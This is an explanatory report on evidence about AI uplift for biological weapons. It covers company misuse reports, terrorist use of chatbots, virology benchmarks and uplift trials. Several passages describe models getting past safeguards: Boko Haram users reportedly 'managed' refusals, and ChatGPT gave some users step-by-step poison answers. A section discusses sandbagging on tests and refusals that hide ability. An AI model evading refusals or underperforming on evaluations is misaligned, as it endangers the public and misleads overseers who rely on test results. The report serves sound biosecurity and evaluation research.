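In another case, a researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones. The company judged the help to be mostly clerical and the uplift limited.

The filters largely allowed the work in the other three cases. One user had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application, in about an hour, on the virus family that includes smallpox. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it. Two other researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, largely in a medical context. One asked it to keep the substances' identities vague in progress reports for a national research programme.

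Anthropic's own staff judged how suspicious these cases were, and outsiders cannot check their judgment because they withheld the names of the institutions and countries. They do not claim that the scientists intended harm. The warning signs they mention include military connections, concealed identities and vague reports, each of which could have an innocent explanation. For example, a scientist in a country where Claude is unavailable has to hide their location to use it for any purpose. Anthropic says it banned the accounts in both toxin cases for breaking its regional rules in this way.

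Scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science. An AI company that reads only one researcher's messages would struggle to discover a purpose that the researcher's superiors have concealed.

We can learn little about novices from these cases because all the people described were working scientists. Much of the toxin work passed through Anthropic's filter because the company had designed it mainly to stop novices from making known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. This supports Hersman and Nelson's complaint that safety work pays too little attention to states and organised groups. The report is weaker evidence of uplift. Drafting a grant application in an hour saves time, but Anthropic did not compare the result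 with what the same scientist would have written alone, and even if the proposal were funded, the experiment would still have to succeed. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence that an attack with Claude's help is imminent.

### Requests to ChatGPT

OpenAI has published reports on misuse since February 2024. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks by October 2025. It highlights state repression, scams, cyberattacks and covert influence campaigns. OpenAI found that attackers mostly used AI to do familiar things faster and did not gain new offensive abilities from its models. If Anthropic is right that no company had previously published evidence on biological weapons, this finding provides no evidence about biology.

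In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. Its sources included current and former employees of AI companies and researchers who study biological weapons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the requests concerned poisons. Some users received step-by-step answers that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow (The Decoder, *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*). OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report any of them to the authorities, and the law did not require it to.

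These requests are closer to the usual fear about novices than Anthropic's cases are, but their meaning is even less clear. Users put similar questions to Claude, Gemini and Grok. People familiar with those exchanges said it was unclear whether the users were trying to make weapons or testing what the chatbots would say, according to Mediafax's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary of the investigation. A curious teenager, a novelist and a would-be murderer might type the same question. One user reportedly mentioned killing his parents, which is much stronger evidence of intent, though to commit a murder rather than a mass attack. Clear instructions do not show that the reader could carry them out. The reports do show that OpenAI's safeguards failed in some of these conversations, whatever the users wanted.

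### Boko Haram's AI units

A July 2026 study by Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, draws on 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist group in Nigeria. According to HSToday's summary, *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, both main factions used several commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to plan attacks, repair weapons and improve explosives. Both had set up specialist units that put questions to the models and passed the answers to commanders. Ordinary fighters generally had no access to the chatbots.

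Outside jihadists, some linked to Islamic State, trained selected commanders. One session reportedly brought together 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. The models sometimes refused to answer, but interviewees said trained users could manage these refusals. They also described practical benefits. One former fighter said the group had once sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60, but learned with AI's help that 20 could sometimes be enough.

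The study relies on the memories of former members, who may credit AI with improvements that had other causes. It does not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Boko Haram had been making bombs for years before chatbots existed, so the group could test a model's advice against its own experience. It would have no such experience in biology.

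It is also unclear which models the accounts describe. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates the interviews mostly to 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. The dates matter because companies changed their safeguards considerably over those years, and the study did not test the latest ones.

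Some interviewees said they were open to weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, but the group's use of AI remained conventional. The study matters for biology mainly because it weakens the assumption that violent groups will be slow to adopt AI or will give up when a model refuses. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published by the American think tank CSIS, predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be cumulative rather than revolutionary. The interviews are compatible with that view, since they describe a group that got better at what it already did and show no sign that it moved to a new kind of weapon.

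### What the companies cannot count

Regulators cannot use the figures companies have published to calculate a rate, such as the number of serious attempts per million users. Anthropic says it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but that total covers every kind of violation. In its September report, Anthropic says it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Anthropic does not say how many of the 35 were worrying, and a search of state institutions would not find a lone attacker.

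Counts of blocked requests would be misleading too. If a company blocks 500 biological requests one year and 1,000 the next, more people may have become interested in weapons, but the company may equally have gained users or made its filter stricter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that the company blocked almost all biology questions when it launched this model, so most of the blocked requests probably didn't come from attackers.

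Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. It concludes from them that it should offer advanced biological abilities only to vetted users. That may well be right, but the company selected the examples that support its own policy. OpenAI had an incentive not to publish the conversations that the Wall Street Journal uncovered, because they reflected badly on its safeguards. An independent body with access to several companies' records could correct for both kinds of selection.

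Each company sees only the traffic on its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work, so a request that looks harmless to one company may be part of a project that no company sees as a whole. Some of the work in Anthropic's first biological case moved to other developers' models after Claude refused it.

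Open-weight models leave a larger gap. When someone runs such a model on their own computer, the developer receives nothing, so it cannot block or count the requests. The September report describes a weapons developer who ran a private model alongside Claude. This person was building software for attacks on an opponent's air defences, not working on biology, and Anthropic learned of the private model only because the person was also its customer. People with the strongest reasons to avoid detection are also the most likely to have reason to use only a private model, so the most serious attempts may be the least likely to appear in any company's report.

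## What tests of AI models measure

Company records show what some people asked a model for, but not how much the model could have helped them. Developers and outside testers therefore also test models directly, with no user involved. In the simplest kind of test, a program sends the model a fixed list of questions, called a benchmark, and compares the replies with an answer key. Testers often repeat this ten times and average the results, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. For open-ended questions, a person or a second AI model marks the replies against a list of required points. To test a model working as an agent, testers give it a task and some software, then check what it produces. These tests are cheap enough to repeat for each new model, which trials with volunteers rarely are.

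### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong and asks what to do about it. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that exam-style questions miss this kind of troubleshooting. Many of the questions include an image because scientists often have to interpret ambiguous results by eye, using tacit knowledge. The test focuses on methods that could be used in both harmful and useful research, but leaves out overtly hazardous material.

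eWeek's *AI Surpasses Virologists in Lab Tasks, Sparking Bioweapon Safety Concerns* describes several requirements for the questions. Each question had to be difficult and concern something a competent researcher needs to know, and other experts had to check the answer. The question writers also tried to choose questions whose answers nobody could find online.

Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The scoring is probably part of the reason for this result, which seems low for knowledge that a competent researcher needs. In SecureBio's multiple-response format, the answerer must select all the correct statements from a list to get the mark. Suppose each list has five statements, and an expert judges each one correctly 74% of the time. If the errors are independent, the expert gets all five right on only 22% of the questions (0.74^5).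 Someone who judges 88% of the statements correctly would score 53%. A moderate difference in knowledge can therefore produce a very large difference in scores.

OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% in April 2025, higher than 94% of the roughly three dozen experts. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, scored 38.6%. A year later, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test and every other model SecureBio had tested.

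In May 2026, Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported that the latest models scored 55% to 61%, about as well as teams of leading virologists. The reason these figures are higher than SecureBio's is unclear. Testers can get different results from the same benchmark if they use different instructions or only some of the questions, so a gap of a few points between two reports may not reflect a difference between models.

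A percentile also makes the comparison with experts look more exact than it is, because each expert answered only part of the test. On another SecureBio benchmark, which covers very rare biological knowledge, GPT-5.5 outscored every expert except one, who had answered only two questions.

### Other benchmarks and the Bio Capabilities Index

The same thing has happened on most biology tests. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviews the tests that AI developers use, drawing partly on Lenni Justen's comparison of models with human experts on eight biology benchmarks. Most models scored below the expert level in early 2023. By mid-2025 the best ones were clearly above it and were approaching full marks on most of the benchmarks. The VCT was one of the few on which models could still improve substantially.

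Some of the older benchmarks were never very realistic. In one, models had to find errors inserted into published laboratory instructions. Ho and Berg point out that an attacker could use the correct published version. They consider the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) much more informative about real danger because it tests practical knowledge relevant to work with viruses.

SecureBio combines several of its benchmarks into a single score, the Bio Capabilities Index. SecureBio calculates it with the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI progress. The method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark from all the scores together:

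expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a is 1, one more point of ability raises the expected score to 73%. But a model already four points above the difficulty should score 98%, and one more point raises that only to 99%. Such a benchmark is called "saturated" because it can hardly distinguish a very good model from an even better one.

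The index has risen from one generation of models to the next. It is useful for noticing a sudden jump, but a rise of ten points does not correspond to any particular number of additional people who could make a weapon.

In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues at RAND (2026) looked for questions that still separate models and found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information. A group of difficult tasks still does, and recent models have improved mostly on those. Ellison and colleagues describe these tasks as "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks". Progress on them is more worrying than a higher score on an easy test, but nobody has shown how closely they track the ability to cause harm.

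### Writing instructions and designing DNA

The British government's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, also tests longer pieces of work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes how the institute asked models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory procedures. AI graders marked each protocol from 1 to 10, and a mark below 5 meant that at least one essential component was missing. The institute then had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory to check that the marks were sensible.

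Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024. They now write in seconds what would take an expert several hours, but they remain unreliable on harder work. The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic had PhD-level experts use its Mythos and Opus models to write protocols for complex virology experiments, and that every protocol contained errors that would have made the experiment fail.

The institute found a clearer limit in the design of plasmids, small circular pieces of DNA that scientists use in genetic engineering. Models could find the necessary sequences in online databases, but they struggled to design a whole plasmid. For example, they sometimes put the parts in the wrong order. These results cover models released up to October 2025, so newer models may do better.

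A later benchmark, *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), gives some reason to expect this. It tested eight models on three computer tasks related to building DNA. Experts with a PhD or equivalent experience, working without AI for up to five hours per task, had average scores between 20% and 33%. Every model outperformed the median expert on every task. Two models got perfect scores on a task that involved writing code for a laboratory robot. The models did worst on a design problem that had no published solution and required a new method.

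These experts might have done better at work. They earned $200 per task, and some of their mistakes were in programming rather than biology. The result shows that models are better than many biologists at a short task that combines biology and code, but not that they could replace those biologists in their own laboratories.

Liu and colleagues also tested one task on a physical robot. An OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, wrote code for the robot to join harmless pieces of DNA with a commercial kit. The model succeeded in all three attempts, though a person prepared the robot, told the model where the materials were and passed on error messages until the code ran. The model did better than in the computer version of the test, probably because it did not always check its own work in that version.

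### Viruses that infect bacteria

Biological design tools need a different kind of test because they produce molecules or genomes rather than answers. The best-known example is 16 working bacteriophages, or viruses that infect bacteria, from Stanford University and the Arc Institute. According to the Hindustan Times, the researchers designed them with two models, Evo 1 and Evo 2. These models learn patterns in genetic code much as a chatbot learns patterns in text.

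Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* points out that only some of the AI-designed viruses worked when scientists built and tested them. The scientists could find out which ones worked only by testing them in the laboratory, and the experiment did not measure how much of the scientists' expertise the AI tools could replace.

Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data, and the model performed poorly on proteins from human viruses. This result is reassuring about the released model, but less so about what a similar model could do with different training data.

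*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven chat-based agents could choose and operate design tools. Many scored about 80% when asked to name a suitable tool for a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project. Most could not operate the tools with perfect consistency, often because they mishandled data. Giving them more biological information did not reliably help, so even an expert user might find it hard to guess what an agent needs to know.

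### A score is not a completed task

Most benchmarks test separate steps of a long process. If a process has ten steps and a model gives correct advice on each 90% of the time, the chance that its advice is correct on all ten is only 35% (0.9^10). The chance of success is higher if people can notice a mistake and try again, as they did with the robot. But noticing a mistake takes knowledge, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studied the skills behind past weapons programmes, told the Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help will not know when its advice is bad.

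Users may also get less help from a model than its benchmark scores suggest. Novices who answered VCT questions with the help of AI averaged 28%, well below the scores that recent models achieve alone. Benchmarks test models with well-written questions, which a confused beginner may not ask.

Written tests also do not measure manual skill or access to a laboratory. Ho and Berg accept this criticism but think people may exaggerate the importance of manual skill, since virologists do not seem to consider it a much greater obstacle than other obstacles. They also note that many people already have access to laboratories. Benchmarks could therefore be more informative about a trained biologist who lacks one particular piece of knowledge than about a complete novice, though most public concern is about novices.

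### Hidden ability

A model can get a low score because it refuses to answer. Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions in a SecureBio benchmark on viruses that experts consider especially dangerous. It scores less than 10% if testers count refusals as wrong answers, but higher than GPT-5.5's 64.7% if they leave out the refused questions. Counting refusals measures how the model behaves with its safeguards, while leaving them out is an attempt to measure what it knows. That second score can be too high if the few questions the model agrees to answer are easier than the rest.

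Refusals can also make it look as if models have become less capable over time. SecureBio says some newer models score lower on the Bio Capabilities Index than older ones from the same family because their developers have added safeguards. A refusal does not always mean the model withheld help, since GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then supplied part of the solution.

Testers can also fail to bring out a model's full abilities. When the UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools it gave a model for cyber tasks, the model's success rate rose by almost ten percentage points. The institute warns that its results may generally underestimate what models can do, partly because it often cannot train them further. A determined user with months to experiment might find abilities that a short test missed.

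A model may also score low because of "sandbagging", which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Models can do this when testers tell them to. The institute searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests and found no model that openly reasoned about underperforming without being told to, although a few noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently. Sandbagging is therefore a less pressing explanation for low scores than refusals or poor instructions, but the search would have missed a model that hid its reasoning.

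### Can a low score clear a model?

Ho and Berg share the common view that a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous. An invented example shows when that view is right. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model would give dangerous help. On some test, 95% of the models that would give such help score above the experts, as do 50% of the models that would not. The table shows how the score should change the regulator's estimate under these assumptions and two others.

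| Situation | Dangerous models that pass the expert level | Other models that pass it | Chance of danger after a low score | Chance of danger after a high score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test works well | 95% | 50% | 2% | 32% |
| Some ability stays hidden | 70% | 50% | 13% | 26% |
| Test is saturated | 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% |

The common view is about right when the test works well. A low score reduces the estimate from 20% to 2%, while a high score raises it only to 32%. But if refusals or weak instructions hide the abilities of some dangerous models, a low score leaves the estimate at 13%, which is too high to treat a model as safe. Once almost every model passes, the score no longer changes the estimate.

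A low score is therefore reassuring only if the model attempted the questions, the testers used it skilfully and the questions covered the knowledge an attacker would lack. For an open-weight model, it also matters whether further training could easily add the missing knowledge. High scores on a test that is still hard deserve more weight than they usually get. Outscoring the experts on the VCT in 2025 was a better reason for concern than outscoring them on a textbook quiz, even though it proved nothing about physical work.

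Leading models now outscore all the experts on the VCT, so the expert level no longer separates models that need stricter safeguards from those that do not. The test can still rank models, because even the best miss almost half of the questions. SecureBio could write harder questions and set a higher pass mark. To choose that mark sensibly, however, it would need to know which scores correspond to actual help for people, and it cannot learn that from benchmarks alone.

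## Trials that compare people with and without AI

Benchmarks measure a model's knowledge. Researchers run uplift trials to measure how much that knowledge helps users. In these trials, some people attempt a task with an AI system and others attempt it without one.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the AI system. If participants could choose, the most capable might all choose the AI, and nobody could tell whether they did better because of the AI or because of their ability. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in ways that nobody measured.

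The group without the AI system, known as the control group, usually has internet access, because an attacker without AI would have it too.

Graders should not know which group produced the results they are scoring (a precaution called blinding), because a grader who expects AI to help might score AI users more generously. Participants always know whether they are using a chatbot, so enthusiasm or disappointment can still affect how hard they try.

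One group may also do better by luck. Researchers therefore report a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of effects that fit the data. They may also report a P value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if AI had no effect. By convention, a result with a P value below 0.05 is "statistically significant". A higher P value does not show that AI has no effect.

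### Planning on paper

In the cheapest trials, people write a plan, which experts then score. RAND and OpenAI both published such trials in January 2024. RAND had 36 people, from novices to experts, plan a biological attack. Those who used one language model scored slightly lower than those with only the internet, and those who used another scored slightly higher. Neither difference was significant, and even the plans written with AI had major flaws. The participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so the trial measured the models and their safeguards together.

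OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, and used a version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. Access to the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, and the students' by 0.25. These differences were not statistically significant either. If half of the experts had the model, the trial compared two groups of 25, and a trial of that size is likely to detect only a large effect. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest because the models were much weaker than current ones.

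Anthropic found a larger effect in 2025, when it tested how well its Claude Opus 4 model could help people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Participants with the model scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, below the fivefold increase that the company had decided would indicate significant risk. Ho and Berg, who reviewed developers' biological tests, pointed out that the control group scored 25%. Five times that is 125%, so no model could have met the criterion unless the scale went above 100%.

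Any criterion stated as a ratio becomes harder to meet as the internet becomes more useful to the control group, even if people with AI are getting better too. The largest possible ratio is 100% divided by the control group's score, which is ten if the controls score 10% but only four if they score 25%. A difference in percentage points does not have this problem. Opus 4 raised the score by about 38 points, from 25% to 63%. Anthropic did not treat the result as proof of safety and applied stricter safeguards, saying it could no longer rule out that the model needed them.

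Later trials by Anthropic involved people with PhDs. Its Opus 4.5 model roughly doubled their scores on a task about reconstructing a virus. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview with 33 participants, biologists with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. This difference was significant, but none of the plans was fully workable.

Not every trial with trained biologists has found a benefit from AI. In 2025 Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, asked people with graduate training to predict the consequences of an unfamiliar biological hazard. Those with AI did slightly worse than those without it, though the difference was not statistically significant, and false information from the models misled some of them.

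A written plan can earn 64% of the marks and still fail because of one serious error, so its score is hard to convert into a chance of success. These trials are better evidence that models improve people's plans than that the improved plans would work.

### Computer-based tasks

A trial can avoid some of the judgement needed to score plans by using questions with known answers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices tasks from eight biology benchmarks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, ran the study with SecureBio and university researchers. Participants in the AI group could use several models from 2025 and compare the models' answers.

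The headline result, that novices with AI were "4.16 times more accurate" (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that an answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which is an accuracy of 18%. Zhang and colleagues report about the same change, from roughly 5% to over 17%, so accuracy was about three and a half times as high with AI, not 4.16 times. If the controls' accuracy was exactly 5%, the confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy of 12% to 27% with AI. Even 12% would be a large improvement, but novices with AI still got most answers wrong.

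Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of the eight benchmarks. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 28%, compared with 5% for novices without AI and 22% for expert virologists. They also beat the experts on two of the three other benchmarks that had expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI.

The exception was a long virology task on which novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave every participant the scientific paper that the task was based on, so nobody needed AI to find the relevant knowledge. They also accidentally left out part of the task's instructions, which makes the result less reliable.

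The AI models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model alone scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%. Some participants may have rejected correct answers or failed to ask the right questions. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, novices with AI scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%. A model's score when working alone can therefore overestimate or underestimate what a person will achieve with it.

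Access to AI also made the novices more confident, and their confidence was often misplaced. When participants said they were 100% sure of an answer, those with AI were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without it. In a laboratory, a confident mistake could waste weeks of work.

The study's design was weaker than its narrow-looking interval suggests. Of the 57 participants, ten did the written tasks, which covered six of the eight benchmarks. They alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed rather than random order. This allows a comparison of each person's performance with and without AI, but the results for six benchmarks still depend on ten people. The other 47 did coding tasks, usually one each. Some participants had experience testing AI models, so they may have used them better than a typical novice would.

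Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign, in what they wrote, of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This suggests that safeguards in 2025 rarely obstructed this kind of question. It does not show that nine in ten people could defeat a safeguard, because someone who never met a refusal would also count as having no difficulty.

### From the computer to the laboratory

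Physical work is much harder to test. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, ten novices attempted a harmless task that takes several days, making bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Romero-Severson and colleagues, who published the results in 2025, wanted to separate the ability to describe a procedure from the ability to carry it out. They saw signs that AI helped, but the difference was not significant, and wrong answers from the models sometimes delayed participants.

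With only ten people, almost no result would be convincing. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap in its favour at least as large as four successes out of five with AI and one out of five without it about 10% of the time. The pilot was useful mainly because it showed that such a trial was possible.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial between June and August 2025 with 153 people recruited in the Boston area, none with more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and about half were studying a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and AI.

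Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their main tasks were to grow human cells, join pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Together these tasks stand in for the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial also included a warm-up task in measuring small volumes of liquid and a final task in measuring RNA, a molecule related to DNA. The laboratory was fully equipped, but participants had to choose their own methods and materials. They could try each task as often as they liked.

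People in the AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before random assignment. For the internet group, the researchers blocked chatbots and AI summaries in search results. In exit surveys, four people in this group admitted they had occasionally used AI, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

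The blinding was unusually careful. Participants submitted samples under coded identities, and two couriers with no other role in the assessment shuffled the two groups' samples together before anyone measured them. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance and settled their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. They lowered the pass mark for producing the virus after the trial but before unblinding, so they could not have chosen it to favour one group.

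### Five successes and four

The main outcome was success in all three core tasks. Five of the 76 people with only the internet achieved this (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). The group with AI was 0.79 times as likely to succeed (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), though two more successes would have given it a higher success rate than the internet-only group.

The interval runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. This excludes the effect the trial was designed to detect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, a difference of about 21 points. Specialists and superforecasters had also expected a larger effect than the trial found.

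But the tasks were so difficult that few people in either group finished them, which left the trial with little power to detect smaller effects. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of finding a statistically significant result. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

More people completed the individual tasks, so these results contain more information:

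| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% confidence interval) | P value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.329 |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
| Joining DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.752 |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.290 |

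The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Accounts of the cell growth result differ because Hong and colleagues analysed it in two ways. The table shows their analysis of everyone they assigned to a group, which gave a P value of 0.059, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. When they counted only the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, and the P value fell to 0.025.

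The analysis of all 153 people deserves more weight. Attendance could depend on how well someone's work was going, so random assignment doesn't fully protect against bias in a comparison of only those who kept coming. The test was also one-sided, so it could detect only a benefit from AI. A two-sided test would roughly double both P values. Testing several tasks also makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. A standard correction for the four tasks after the warm-up would require a P value below 0.0125. Hong and colleagues made no such correction because they considered each task a separate skill.

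People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. AI probably helped with this task, but a single trial with a borderline result isn't enough to be sure.

Participants with AI also got further through the tasks they did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step has completed the first four, so a few successful people can raise the figures for many steps. In a statistical model that accounts for this order, the probability that AI helped people advance was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

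### What the interval leaves open

Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts from a broad range of plausible effects and narrows it using the data. The model uses the results from each task to refine the estimates for the others, and allows for differences in skill between participants. It estimates that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

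This is a different quantity from the ratio of 0.79 for the three core tasks together, although the two intervals have the same upper limit. For those tasks, the model gives a ratio of 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35). That estimate is above 1 even though fewer people with AI completed the sequence, because the model also uses their better results on single tasks. Hong and colleagues added this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they registered in advance.

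If 10% of novices can complete a task with the internet alone, a ratio of 1.42 means that 14% could complete it with AI, with an interval from 7% to 26%. The model gives a probability of only about one in 40 that the true ratio is higher than 2.62, so a fivefold increase is very unlikely for an average novice using the AI models of mid-2025. AI could still more than double the success rate, but the model also gives a probability of about one in seven that AI does not help at all.

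A modest effect on each task could become a large one over a long project. If AI made each of three tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed, and success in one were unrelated to success in the others, completing all three would be 2.9 times as likely (1.42³). The statistical model's direct estimate for the whole sequence is much lower, at 1.32, probably because the same people tended to do well on several tasks and AI did not seem to help with joining DNA. A weapons project would have many more stages, and the trial cannot show how the effects would combine across them.

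The interval also describes an average. An attack needs only one capable person, and a trial with 77 people in each group would probably miss an effect confined to one novice in a thousand. Even if nobody in the AI group had completed a harder task, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 4% (3/77, by the rule of three). Hong and colleagues found no kind of person who benefited more, such as those with more experience of biology or AI, but they could check this only for cell growth, the one task after the warm-up that many people completed.

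In some ways the trial was easier than a real attack. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or hide what they were doing, and they worked on separate tasks rather than carrying one project through to a finished product. In other ways it was harder. Participants could study only during the sessions, could not ask another person for help, and had only 156 hours. An attacker might have years and a much stronger motive. These differences affect both groups, so nobody knows whether the ratio would be higher or lower outside the laboratory.

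### Wrong answers

Participants with AI averaged 23 prompts a day, but the heaviest users were not clearly more successful. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Joe Torres, who led the study, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". This was particularly damaging when participants had to join pieces of DNA, where the models often recommended the wrong materials. People with AI made their first request for materials sooner than those without it, but they were no quicker to make a correct one.

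*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports that SecureBio and RAND's November analysis of the participants' conversations with the models found such wrong advice was common. The paper also found that advice became more accurate between the mid-2025 and 2026 models. In its example, the older model recommends the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong way to join them, and the newer model gets both right.

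The conversations cannot show how many more people would have succeeded with correct advice, because no group in the trial reliably received it. Some might have chosen the right materials and still failed at the lab work. The internet group avoided the models' mistakes, yet only 18% of its members completed the DNA task. A new trial would be needed to test whether better advice leads to more completed tasks.

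### Why computer and laboratory results differ

Accuracy rose about 3.5-fold in the computer-based study, while the best estimate for a typical laboratory task is a 1.4-fold increase. Both studies used models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, so newer models in one study cannot explain the gap.

The control groups partly explain why AI helped more with the virology questions than with the laboratory tasks. The questions were meant to be hard to look up, so people with only the internet were bound to do badly. The laboratory tasks used standard methods that appear in videos and textbooks, and more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which left less room for AI to improve results.

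The tasks also require different skills. An expert has already written out a benchmark question in full, so a participant can paste it into a chatbot and submit the reply. In a laboratory, the novice has to notice that something looks wrong, work out which details matter and describe them. Photographs might have helped, but 40% of the people with AI never uploaded one. The novice must then carry out the advice correctly and, if it was bad, may not find out for several days.

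The computer-based study is better evidence about access to knowledge, and the laboratory trial about what novices can do with it, but neither result directly measures the danger. The laboratory trial is more relevant to a regulator concerned about physical weapons, although its small number of successes makes it much less precise.

### How quickly the results age

Four new leading models came out while the laboratory trial was running, and participants received two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, only in the last weeks. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, developers had released better models. No published laboratory trial has tested novices with the models of 2026.

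A finding of no clear uplift goes out of date sooner than a finding of large uplift. If a 2025 model had helped novices a great deal, later models would probably do so too. A 2025 model's failure to help is much weaker evidence about later models, especially if its errors were the reason. Users may also become more skilled, as people who work with chatbots every day learn to ask better questions and recognise unreliable answers.

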